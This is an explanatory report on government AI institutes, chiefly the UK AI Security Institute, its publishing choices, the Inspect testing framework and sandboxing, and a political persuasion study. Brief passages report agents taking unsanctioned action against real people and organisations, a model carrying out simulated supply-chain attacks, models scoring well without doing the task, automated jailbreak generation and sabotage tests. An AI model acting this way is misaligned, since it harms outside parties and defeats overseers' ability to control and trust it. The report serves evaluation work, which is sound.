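# Research papers and open-source testing tools from government AI institutes

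## Government AI institutes and their reasons for publishing

A government AI institute is a public body, made up largely of technical researchers, that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks on behalf of a state. Britain and the United States both announced one in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. Singapore, Canada, France and the European Union have bodies that do some of the same work. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes are all technical organisations inside government, with no regulatory powers and a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI. Unlike the others, the EU AI Office also enforces a law.

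Several of these institutes publish research papers, and some release their testing software for anyone to use, though neither is an obvious job for civil servants. Doing so may make the institutes better at their work or distract them from it, depending partly on what that work is. The British institute, which other countries copied, is the best example of this.

### The British institute

The institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team that the British government announced in April 2023 and backed with £100 million. At the AI Safety Summit that November, ministers made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. Its founding document is *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) presented to Parliament. The institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances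 in AI. DSIT gave it three jobs: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, academics and the public. The plan therefore included publication from the start, with the qualification that the institute would share its findings "appropriately".

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had studied bias a year earlier. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described an experiment in which a language model gave career advice to invented teenagers. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent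 parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and mostly suggested becoming a historian. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of strains in AI governance, treats the change of scope as a weakness because the decision was political rather than technical and the institute has no basis in legislation.

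Ministers moved the AI Security Institute again in July 2026, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, according to *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The institute says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

A regulator has legal powers to demand documents, set conditions or keep a product off the market. UK AISI has none of these powers. DSIT wrote that the institute would bear no responsibility for decisions to release a model. A year later, *Our First Year*, by the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, added that its tests are not "government safety certificates". *Safety first?* (2024), a critique by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, compares the arrangement to testing new drugs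 to standards that the drug company sets, with a regulator who cannot refuse approval. Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) asked in October whether the institute is still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grow.

AI institutes also differ from standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publish agreed rules for making or measuring something, usually developed by large committees. An AI institute can supply the measurements that such rules depend on, and Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, set out three ways for the two to work together. The older bodies have wider membership and more legitimacy, as Araujo and colleagues noted, but they are often slow. The distinction is less clear in the United States, because the American institute is part of the National Institute of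 Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency.

UK AISI differs from a university laboratory mostly in its access. Companies let it test some models before release, and its staff can work with secret material. DSIT argued that only governments can evaluate risks to national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. In return for this access, the institute's researchers give up some freedom, working to government priorities and withholding some of their findings.

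### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured, repeatable test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The simplest kind is a written exam, in which staff give a series of models the same questions and compare the scores. The AI Safety Institute found that accuracy on a set of 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

Exams are quick but shallow, so the institute also uses red-teaming, in which experts spend time trying to get harmful help from a model or break its safeguards. Human uplift studies, like medical trials, compare groups of people. Some attempt a task with the model and others with existing tools such as web search, and the difference in their results is an estimate of what the model adds. The institute also tests agents, which are AI models that act in steps using tools such as a command line or a browser.

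DSIT argued that the government should run such tests because, in 2023, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and outsiders could not verify the results. The UK government's launch press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, said more bluntly that developers should not be "marking their own homework". Ministers also wanted early warning of dangerous capabilities and enough understanding of the technology to make policy for it.

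The Ada Lovelace Institute doubts that evaluations can be relied on so heavily. A developer can train a model on the test questions. The public version may differ from the one a government institute tested, and testing a model on its own shows little about the safety of a product built on it. The AI Safety Institute acknowledged some of these limits from the start, calling its evaluations preliminary and not comprehensive.

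### Four kinds of output

Independent specialists criticise peer-reviewed papers before a journal or conference publishes them. In December 2025 the journal *Science* published an AI Security Institute study of how conversational AI persuades people. Academic researchers are the main readers, but the review also helps officials who cannot check the statistics themselves.

A preprint is a paper made public before outside review, or without it. It can reach readers months earlier than a reviewed paper, which matters when the models in the study may soon be out of date. Safety researchers at companies and other institutes read preprints for their methods. An institution issues a technical report under its own name, also without outside review. For instance, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 draws on two years of evaluations. According to the UK government's *AI Security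 Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the report will inform policy decisions and guide work with AI developers.

Institutes also publish reports on specific models. Some come from pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders evaluate a model before its developer releases it. The AI Security Institute and the US centre tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way in late 2024. In July 2026 the two bodies published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. Developers can use such reports to fix weaknesses, and security officials can use them to judge what capabilities attackers may soon have.

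The institutes publish software for engineers who run tests themselves. They release it as open source, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. UK AISI's best-known tool is Inspect, a framework for running evaluations. Ilott and Leung reported in 2024 that other governments and some leading developers were already using it. UK AISI's 2026 releases include Transect, which helps evaluators follow what an agent did, and optstop, which ends a test once the estimates are precise or stable enough.

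Most advice to ministers stays private, but some is published. On 30 November, UK AISI's directors wrote an open letter to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The same day, The Straits Times reported the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

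### The case for publishing

The most common argument for publishing is that it keeps government staff up to date in a fast-moving field, because people who write papers have to read other people's. But a team could run experiments, share the results only inside government, and perhaps stay just as current. The argument therefore holds only if publishing itself adds something, such as conversation with outside specialists or a deadline that forces staff to finish. If it does, an institute that stops publishing should eventually start to use outdated methods.

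Supporters also expect publishing to attract people whom government pay would not. Researchers who may later return to a university or company need a public record of their work. Araujo and colleagues thought that a focus on advanced technical work may have helped the institutes hire well-known figures, including Geoffrey Irving in Britain and Paul Christiano in the United States. But UK AISI has other attractions, including early access to unreleased models and priority on government supercomputers. Evidence for the claim would have to separate the effect of publishing from the effects of these attractions, for example by showing that applicants name publication as a reason for joining or that researchers leave when managers restrict it.

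Publishing also lets outsiders find mistakes in an institute's methods. DSIT's complaint that nobody could verify the companies' private evaluations applies equally to a private evaluation by a government. UK AISI is only partly open to this scrutiny. In 2024, then called the AI Safety Institute, it said that it keeps the details of its methodology confidential to prevent manipulation and aims to publish a selection of results. It does sometimes publish embarrassing findings about its own work. In 2026 it disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. A case in which an outside critic found an error and the institute changed its practice would be evidence that this scrutiny works.

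Defenders of shared software also argue that it saves others from building the same tools. Araujo and colleagues saw a risk that institutes in different countries would duplicate each other's work, and Japan's institute planned from the outset to use other institutes' evaluations and do no research and development of its own. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* credits Inspect with sharing evaluation capacity across borders. Download counts are weak evidence that a shared tool has prevented duplicate work. An institute or company that uses the tool in its regular work, has no rival tool of its own, and sends improvements back would be more convincing evidence.

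### The case against

One objection to publishing is that it takes staff time away from work only a government can do, such as running secret tests, while a university could write many of the papers. The AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model, and by Ilott and Leung's count it tested 16 in its first year. The effect of research on other duties is hard to see at an institute without legal deadlines. It should be easier to see at a regulator that employs researcher-reviewers, scientists who both run a research programme and judge companies' applications. If the objection is right, reviews there should slow down or get worse as research grows.

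The incentives that come with publishing may do more harm than the hours it takes. Journals and conferences reward novelty, but a government sometimes needs a routine answer, such as whether last year's test still works. DSIT tried to guard against this by directing the AI Security Institute towards research that academia and industry cannot or do not do. Whether the institute has kept to that is debatable. Its work includes simulations of multi-step cyber-attacks, but also a paper on how the phrasing of a user's message affects a model's tendency to flatter, which many universities could have written. To support this objection, a critic would need to identify papers that no official, developer or tester ever used.

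A publication can also reveal dangerous or confidential information. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, inputs that get round a model's safeguards, against the best-defended systems. Such work helps the firms that maintain the safeguards, but it could also help people who want to defeat them. The institute therefore withholds some information. Its *Our Research Agenda* omits all detail of its work on dual-use science, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. This claim may be the hardest to settle, because harm from a paper is difficult to trace. A documented attack that drew on an institute's publication would be evidence for it, as would a leaked trade secret.

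The remaining objection is that publishing can make an institute depend on the companies it tests. Its evaluations need access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and in Britain the companies grant that access voluntarily. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes the influence of all such institutes as dependent on political backing and industry cooperation. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given UK AISI the access it requested to their latest models. An institute that wants to test a developer's next model has a reason to word its report on the current one gently, and joint papers with the developer could strengthen that reason.

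Some of this dependence would exist even if the institute published nothing. A public report can also embarrass a company in a way a private memo cannot. In September 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. If the objection is right, such reports should be rare, or milder about the companies whose cooperation the institute needs most.

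### Where to look for evidence

Inspect is a good test of the claim about shared tools because outsiders can see who uses the code and who contributes to it. Singapore, Japan and the international network of institutes help test whether the claim also holds for governments that might otherwise have built their own tools. Four British publications provide evidence on outside criticism, the choice between publishable and useful questions, and what was withheld. Hiring, pay and departures at UK AISI provide evidence on the claim about recruitment.

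The US centre published evaluations and then stopped, so one can compare scrutiny of its work and how well it kept current before and after. To study dependence on companies, one can compare Britain, whose institute has no legal powers, with the European Union, whose AI Office does. Older American regulators have the longest record. Their scientists were publishing well before the first AI institute opened, while also reviewing applications.

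## Inspect: the British institute's open-source testing software

Inspect is a free Python package for running evaluations of language models. UK AISI's engineers built it for their own tests and released it in May 2024. Two well-known testing organisations have since moved, or begun to move, from their own software to Inspect. A public record also shows who changes the code and how often. Readers can therefore judge, better than for most government software, whether sharing the tool saved other people work and how much work it takes to maintain.

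### How an evaluation works

An Inspect evaluation starts with a task, which combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is usually a table with one column for the model's input and another for the right answer or marking guidance. The solver is the procedure for getting an answer from the model. The simplest solver passes on the question and collects the reply, but a solver can also add instructions, hold a conversation over several turns or give the model tools. The scorer marks the result by comparing text or by using another model to grade it.

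The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, the package's documentation, introduces these parts with a small evaluation modelled on the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to find out whether a person can recognise that someone else holds a false belief. In one of the stories, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry, and the model has to say where Hannah will look for it. The target answer is "pantry". (A question about Noah, who missed the move, would be harder.) Without the opening lines that load the components, and with comments added, the program is this:

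```python
@task
def theory_of_mind():
    return Task(
        # the stories, questions and target answers
        dataset=example_dataset("theory_of_mind"),
        # how to get an answer out of the model
        solver=[chain_of_thought(), generate(), self_critique()],
        # how to mark that answer
        scorer=model_graded_fact(),
    )
```

The label `@task` lets Inspect find the evaluation in the file. The solver has three steps. `chain_of_thought()` tells the model to reason before it answers, `generate()` sends the prompt and collects the reply, and `self_critique()` has the model criticise its answer and improve it. To mark the reply, `model_graded_fact()` asks a language model whether it agrees with the target. A simple text comparison would work poorly because the reply may be a whole paragraph about Hannah.

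The command `inspect eval theory.py --model openai/gpt-4` runs the test in the file theory.py on GPT-4. Changing the model name at the end of the command runs the same test on a model from Anthropic, Google or another provider. Every run saves a log, by default in a folder called "logs", and the command `inspect view` opens it in a browser. The log covers individual questions as well as the overall score, so a reviewer can see whether a low score came from the model's answers or from errors in marking.

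The same structure works for agents, except that the solver becomes a loop. The model requests a tool such as a command line, Inspect runs the command and returns the output, and the model chooses its next step. The loop ends when the model gives its answer or reaches the evaluator's limit on messages, time or tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). *Inspect AI*, the UK AI Security Institute's index to the documentation, also lists a component that lets a human attempt the same computing task for comparison.

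An agent's commands could damage real systems, so Inspect can run them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the UK AI Security Institute explained that Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model requests. An agent that wrecks its sandbox should therefore have no direct route to Inspect, although the institute acknowledged that a future agent might try to attack Inspect from inside the sandbox.

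The toolkit offers several levels of isolation. Docker Compose, the easiest to start with, runs the agent in software containers. A Kubernetes plugin can simulate more complex environments, and a Proxmox plugin puts the agent on separate virtual machines for high-risk work. Evaluators also have to decide which tools the agent gets, how well to protect the host computer and how much of the network the agent can reach. Sandboxing is meant to prevent harm like that in the August 2026 testing incident, in which the institute's agents took action against real people and organisations.

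### Reading a score

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets 60% of them right. Those questions are a sample of all the questions the evaluator could have asked, and a different 200 would probably have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures how far such scores typically fall from the model's underlying success rate. For a proportion p on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 7 points, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 67%.

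Suppose a rival model scores 66% on the same number of questions, with a standard error of about 3.3 points. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes two ways to compare models. The simpler one treats the two sets of answers as independent and combines their standard errors, which gives √(3.5² + 3.3²), or about 4.8 points. The 95% interval for the six-point gap then runs from about −3 to +15. Because that includes zero, the rival's higher score does not by itself show that it is better. The evaluator would need about 500 questions per model for the interval around a six-point gap to exclude zero.

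If both models answered the same 200 questions, the evaluator can instead compare them question by question, which removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the score differences divided by √N, where N is the number of questions. It depends on how often the models disagree. Suppose the rival solved 24 questions that the first model failed, and failed 12 that the first model solved. The gap is still six points, but the standard error falls to about 3 points and the interval runs from just above zero to about 12. With 60 disagreements, 36 in the rival's favour and 24 against, the interval would include zero again. This calculation requires each model's score on every question, which Inspect's logs contain but a published table of averages does not.

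Models also give different answers to the same question on different runs. Inspect can repeat every question K times, and Abbas and colleagues chose K using a rule from Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic. They ran 100 random questions ten times each, then measured how much a model's score varied on a single question, on average, and how much scores varied between questions. K is large enough once the first variance divided by K is much smaller than the second. More repeats after that cost money and barely improve the estimate.

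Abbas and colleagues concluded that nobody should trust a single run, or a leaderboard that ranks models by average score without error bars. But even good error bars cover only sampling error, and they would be just as narrow if the scorer were marking correct answers wrong.

### From a package to a platform

The software is almost as old as the institute. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, dates the code repository to 14 November 2023, less than two weeks after the AI Safety Summit, and the first public package to April 2024. When the institute officially released Inspect in May, its technical team had just passed 30 researchers, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform* quotes the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as hoping that Inspect would be "a building block" for other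 AI institutes, research organisations and universities.

JJ Allaire, the engineer who created Inspect, had previously worked on RStudio, a widely used program for statistics. Allaire (2024), in *Case Study*, gave trust as a main reason for making the code open, because outsiders could check the methods and users would have a say in how the methods developed. Allaire also expected that open code could help the institute influence the standards and practices that others follow.

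Inspect's users needed tests to run on the software. In November 2024 the institute launched Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made tests, with the British organisation Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had been writing their own versions of the same tests, which duplicated work and left the versions without outside review. Tests for agents had been especially slow to set up, but the library let users start one with a single command. The collection grew from dozens of tests at launch to more than 90 by September 2025 and more than 200 by June 2026. The tests cover coding, mathematics, cybersecurity, general knowledge and other subjects.

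A testing team also needs computers, data and a safe way to reach the models, and most teams build all of this from scratch. On 18 June 2026 the institute published its own arrangements as the AISI Engineering Playbook. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* divides them into five layers:

- Evaluate is the framework for writing and running tests.
- Isolate is the sandboxing, with stronger containment for riskier work.
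- Connect sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, so that the organisation can audit the calls and control their cost.
- Run is the platform a researcher works on, including the machine, the data and the computing power.
- Scale is for hosting the largest open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) on supercomputers.

The AI Security Institute published the code for some of these layers but only described others. A researcher can use one component, and an organisation can use the whole plan for "building their own AISI". In July, the institute also described an exercise in which its engineers used frontier models to search its research platform for misconfigurations.

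### Transect and transcripts too long to read

By 2026 agents were producing far more text in a single test than a person could review. The UK AI Security Institute already had a tool for searching transcripts, Inspect Scout. Its *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* explained that the tool helps evaluators find out why an agent failed as well as how often. On 7 October 2026 the institute released Transect, which uses Scout to turn a long transcript into a timeline.

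In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) described how the tool works. The evaluator first writes a specification for a family of tests, with background on the task and a list of activities to look for. Transect then numbers the main agent's outputs in order. Some of its scanners extract recorded facts, such as when a human operator sent a message or how many tokens a step used. Others use a language model as a judge to label what the agent was doing at each point. The report lines up the facts and labels and links each to the passage it came from.

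For their demonstration, Pilditch and colleagues used a run of almost 13 million tokens from CRUX, an outside project. CRUX gives an agent a research brief based on a finished but unpublished paper, and the agent has to write its own paper. In this run, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a way to detect when changes in incoming data would make a classifier less accurate. It launched 79 sub-agents, which produced 89% of the tokens.

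The timeline showed that the agent wrote a great deal but rarely came up with ideas. The judge labelled only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis. Drafting and reviewing the manuscript took about three quarters of the tokens used for new work, while devising solutions took about 22,000 tokens. Pilditch and colleagues also could not confirm 18 of the agent's 46 references in three scholarly registries, compared with 4 of the 69 in the human paper. Giving the finished manuscript a single mark would have hidden most of these problems.

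The labels are weaker evidence than the token counts. The judge that assigned them was also Claude Opus 4.7. It gave 82% of the outputs the same research label in all five passes, but a model can repeat a mistake, and Pilditch and colleagues had no labels from human experts to check it against. They acknowledged that allowing one label per output may have hidden ideas that came up in the middle of other work. This was also a single run, which is weak evidence of how the agent usually behaves.

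Transect is fairly reassuring about whether publishing distracts an institute. UK AISI has to read long transcripts for its own evaluations, so it would have needed something like Transect even if it hadn't planned to write a paper.

### Evaluators who switched

Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, announced on 13 November 2024 that, after trying Inspect for three months, it would build all its new evaluations in Inspect and retire its own framework. Its announcement, *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, also lists the drawbacks of switching. Apollo would lose control over basic design decisions, and it already disliked one of them, Inspect's looser checks on the types of data that pass through a program. General-purpose software would suit Apollo's work less well than software built specifically for that work. New features might take longer to arrive,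 and moving the old tests to Inspect could take weeks and introduce bugs.

On the other hand, Apollo wanted to stop duplicating other teams' work on problems such as secure sandboxes. It had also found it painful to convert its tests for partners that used different software. The trial removed much of the worry about slow support, because Allaire's team often answered complex questions within hours and added some features by the morning after Apollo asked for them.

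In the Playbook announcement, UK AISI quoted Apollo as citing features that would take it "months to build ourselves", namely sandboxes and tools for looking inside models. Apollo was describing features it expected Inspect to add in future, so the quotation shows what Apollo hoped to save in 2024, not what it did save. Apollo's decision to retire its framework is stronger evidence, because it meant giving up software that already worked.

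METR, an American nonprofit that studies how well agents do long tasks, had its own open-source testing tool, *Vivaria*. METR now tells visitors to *Vivaria* that it is moving its internal work to Inspect and winding down new features for the old tool, and that new projects should consider Inspect instead. Mischa Spiegelmock, of METR's technical staff, called Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations and said that METR also contributes code. METR is therefore close to an ideal example of a shared tool preventing duplicate work.

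Some of the duplication may have moved to the software used to run Inspect at scale. METR's *Hawk* is a platform for running large numbers of Inspect evaluations on cloud computers. The software registry PyPI also lists Inspect Flow, which has much the same purpose, and the Playbook describes the institute's own platform for researchers. Tests and logs can pass between these systems because they are all built on Inspect, but several teams are still building ways to run it on many machines.

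There is less evidence of adoption by governments. UK AISI says that other government institutions have adopted Inspect and its sandboxes, but names only a few, including the US centre. Singapore has its own toolkit, Project Moonshot. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the institute showed the Playbook to fellow members of the international network in Seoul that year, but this doesn't show that any of them adopted it.

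Academics also use Inspect. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, runs on it, and its developers note that the AstaBench project does too. BenchMarker uses Inspect's solvers and scorers in an unusual way. When it examines a test, the solver returns the questions themselves, and the scorers then check them for bad writing or shortcuts to the right answer.

### Use by AI developers

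Model developers and outside evaluators have different reasons to use a government's testing software, so their use has to be counted separately. Outside evaluators who use the same tools can compare their results more easily. A developer that uses those tools may also learn what the government is likely to find.

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer using Inspect. In October 2025 it released Petri, which The Decoder reported runs on Inspect. In Petri, one model plays out scenarios with the model under test, and another scores the transcripts for deception, flattery and similar behaviour. Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evidence for other developers is less specific. Allaire wrote in 2024 that frontier laboratories had contributed to Inspect, but did not name them.

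UK AISI, in turn, made Petri, a tool written by Anthropic, a major part of its tests of whether models, including Anthropic's own, would sabotage AI research. Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, so that others would regard the results as neutral. Because the code is open, a rival company can also check whether the scoring favours Claude, although the developer of a model being tested also knows the test very well.

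### Upkeep and a small core of developers

UK AISI counted more than 240 contributors to Inspect by June 2026, up from over 50 in November 2024, but the work is clearly less widely shared than that total suggests. In the year to September 2025, Ecosyste.ms recorded 1,403 proposed changes to the code from 128 accounts. Allaire's two accounts made 570 of the proposals and the next busiest account made 313, so two people made 63% of them. More than half of the accounts proposed only one change. These counts are a rough measure of the work because changes vary greatly in size.

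The fast support that persuaded Apollo depended on this small group, and its leading member, Allaire, no longer works only from inside the government. By June 2026 he had founded Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that took over Petri. Alexandra Abbas, who had helped run Inspect Evals at Arcadia Impact, was also at Meridian when she co-wrote the Transect paper. Anthropic listed Inspect and Scout among Meridian's tools, and *Evals*, the UK AI Security Institute's catalogue of ready-made tests, directs users to Meridian's pages for some of them. The British government now relies on an outside organisation for part of the software behind its tests.

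The licence lets anyone copy the code and keep developing it, so Meridian could not take Inspect away from the institute or from Apollo. Allaire could also continue working on it from outside, whereas experts who leave a government institute usually stop working on its software altogether. Still, too few people know the code well, and a copy is of limited use if nobody has time to maintain it.

Staff time is best documented for Inspect Evals, which Arcadia Impact had maintained under contract to UK AISI since January 2025. The figures come from *Inspect Evals*, Arcadia's appeal for funding. By September 2025 Arcadia had delivered about £110,000 of work. Arcadia then asked the institute to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5, and got enough for 1.2. The new contract was worth £53,000 for three months, equivalent to £212,000 a year, or about 0.3% of the institute's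 reported annual budget of £66 million.

Arcadia estimated that this would cover about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed just to answer bug reports and review code promptly. It asked for $50,000 to fill the gap, and individual donors provided it. One of them, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, thought the work deserved hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars from a larger funder. Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, had also paid to coordinate volunteers, who worked in five-week groups to convert tests from published papers for the library.

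The public evidence of staff time spent on Inspect is mostly the record of code changes, and some of that work came from outside government. Duong reported in *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect* that a grant-funded project had stretched to seven months and produced 56 accepted changes to the family of tools, half of them to the core package. Reviewing such contributions also takes time. By November 2026 another London nonprofit, Generality Labs, was maintaining Inspect Evals. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the project would accept code only from people it had approved in advance, but anyone else could report problems or list a test they hosted themselves.

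The direct cost to UK AISI of sharing the library was therefore small. If the institute lost anything, it was more likely the attention of its few expert engineers. But Art O'Cathain, a software engineer at the institute, said that bug reports and requests from users of Inspect Evals had also helped guide the development of Inspect. O'Cathain was writing in support of Arcadia's appeal, so praise is to be expected, but the claim is specific and plausible.

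### One mistake, many users

A fault in a private tool misleads one organisation, but Abbas and colleagues, who maintained Inspect Evals at the time, warned that a fault in a shared library could spread across the whole field. They also warned that evaluators who all used the same tests might overlook the same abilities.

This had already begun to trouble users by September 2025, when six people at UK AISI and two at the US centre sent Arcadia detailed feedback. Some tests crashed. Worse, others failed silently, for example because someone had set up a tool badly or a model had found a way to score well without doing the task. An update to outside software could also change a test's behaviour without anyone noticing. Users who did not trust the library ran their own checks first, repeating some of the work that sharing was supposed to save. Errors can also pass from one government to another.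 A UK AISI researcher noted that the US centre had built its version of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, from the one in Inspect Evals.

To catch mistakes, the maintainers ran frontier models on part of each new test and investigated if the score differed by more than 5% from the original result. But to save money, contributors often used only 10 to 20% of the questions. For a 200-question test, a 20% subset is 40 questions, and a 60% success rate on those has a standard error of about 8 points. A correct version could easily fail the check by chance, and a faulty one could pass. The maintainers knew that the small samples were a weakness and wanted cheaper ways to choose more informative ones.

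A questionable design choice can spread in the same way as a bug. Most evaluations of agents cap how much computing an agent may use. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute published results suggesting that modest caps had made models look less capable at cyber tasks than they were. If many evaluators copy a low cap from a shared test, their results will all be too low, and people might trust them more because they agree. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, by researchers at the institute, makes the related point that pass rates do not show whether a model reached its answer by disruptive means.

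The defence of shared code is that many people look for its faults. By September 2025, 192 accounts had reported almost 500 issues with Inspect, and each correction reaches every user who updates. This works well for crashes, which people notice. Silent errors are more dangerous, and the best protection against them is to read the transcripts or occasionally repeat an important test with independently written code. Writing separate code duplicates some of the work that sharing saves, but an institute would need to do it only for the results that matter most.

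### Test questions in training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet. If a test's questions and answers are online, a model may learn them, and its score will reflect memory as well as ability. Abbas and colleagues called this a persistent problem. Tests with private questions avoid it, but their owners restrict access in different ways, which made them hard to run in Inspect Evals.

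The objection applies to published questions and much less to Inspect, because an institute can release the software and still write secret tests to run on it. It applies more to the Inspect Evals library, although most of its tests come from published papers, so the questions were often public before they were added. Making a test easier to run may still encourage developers to train towards it.

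A leaked public test also remains useful for some purposes. Staff at UK AISI and elsewhere run the library's tests to confirm that they have connected a new model properly, or to check a strange result from another evaluation. A somewhat inflated score is good enough for these checks, but not for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold of danger.

Jay Bailey, the library's head of technology and a former UK AISI engineer, suggested that anyone about to publish a test should ask whether they would be happy for AI companies to train on it. They might not be for a test of advanced mathematics, but they might be for one of moral reasoning under uncertainty, because training on it could improve the model in a way people want. By this standard, tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyber-attacks should mostly stay private.

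Keeping test questions secret also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. As a compromise, Canada's AI institute proposed in 2026 that evaluators disclose a test's purpose and method and withhold only sensitive material, such as weapons-related or cyber questions and the details of successful jailbreaks.

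## Four publications from the British institute

UK AISI can release its software without revealing its test questions, but a research paper is of little use if it leaves out the findings. In 2025 and 2026 the institute published a study of political persuasion, a preprint written with Anthropic, a technical report on an OpenAI model and an account of a failure in its own testing. The four differ in how far outsiders could check them and in whether anyone seems to have used the results.

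### How chatbots change political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) investigated what makes a chatbot good at changing people's political views. One fear was that bigger models would be more persuasive, giving an advantage to whoever controlled them. Another was that chatbots would use personal information to tailor their arguments.

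The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in Britain for three experiments with 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked for an average of nine minutes to a model that tried to change their mind, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. An effect of 10 points means that the people a model tried to persuade finished, on average, 10 points closer to its position than the control group did.

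| What changed | Comparison | Extra effect |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's post-training | GPT-4o from March 2025 against GPT-4o from August 2024 | 3.5 points |
| Training to persuade | Open models with and without a second model choosing their replies | 2.3 points |
| Instructions | Told to use facts and evidence, against told only to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Size | Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
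| Personalisation | Model with and without information about the person | 0.4 points |

Post-training, the stage at which a developer adjusts how a model behaves after it has learned from a large body of text, mattered more than model size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that even a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only about 3.2 points, less than the difference between two versions of GPT-4o. They put the largest relative gain from post-training at 51% and the relative gain from better instructions at 27% (from 8.3 points to 10.6).

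The second model in the table predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would do most to change the person's mind. Using it raised the small open model Llama 3.1-8B from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Beckwith's summary for the journal's publisher, *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, led with this result because it means a political campaign or a foreign government would not need a frontier model.

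The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The errors themselves do not seem to have helped, because when the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

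These effects are large for a nine-minute conversation, and about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. But the participants were paid to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged that few people may choose to have a long, fact-filled argument with a chatbot in ordinary life. The study is therefore better evidence of what chatbots can do than of their current effect on elections.

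Five of the ten authors worked at UK AISI, and the others came from Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. They released the preprint in July 2025, and *Science* published the peer-reviewed version, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, on 4 December. The final abstract kept the main figures but dropped the description of the findings as "contrary to popular concerns". It also added that size and personalisation had smaller effects, which made it more precise.

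There is little public evidence that officials or developers used the study. The UK government says that developers have used the institute's findings to strengthen safeguards, but its examples are about cyber tasks and the behaviour of agents. Later research supported one of the study's predictions, that AI might become more persuasive than the best human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than a group of elite competitive debaters that included four world champions.

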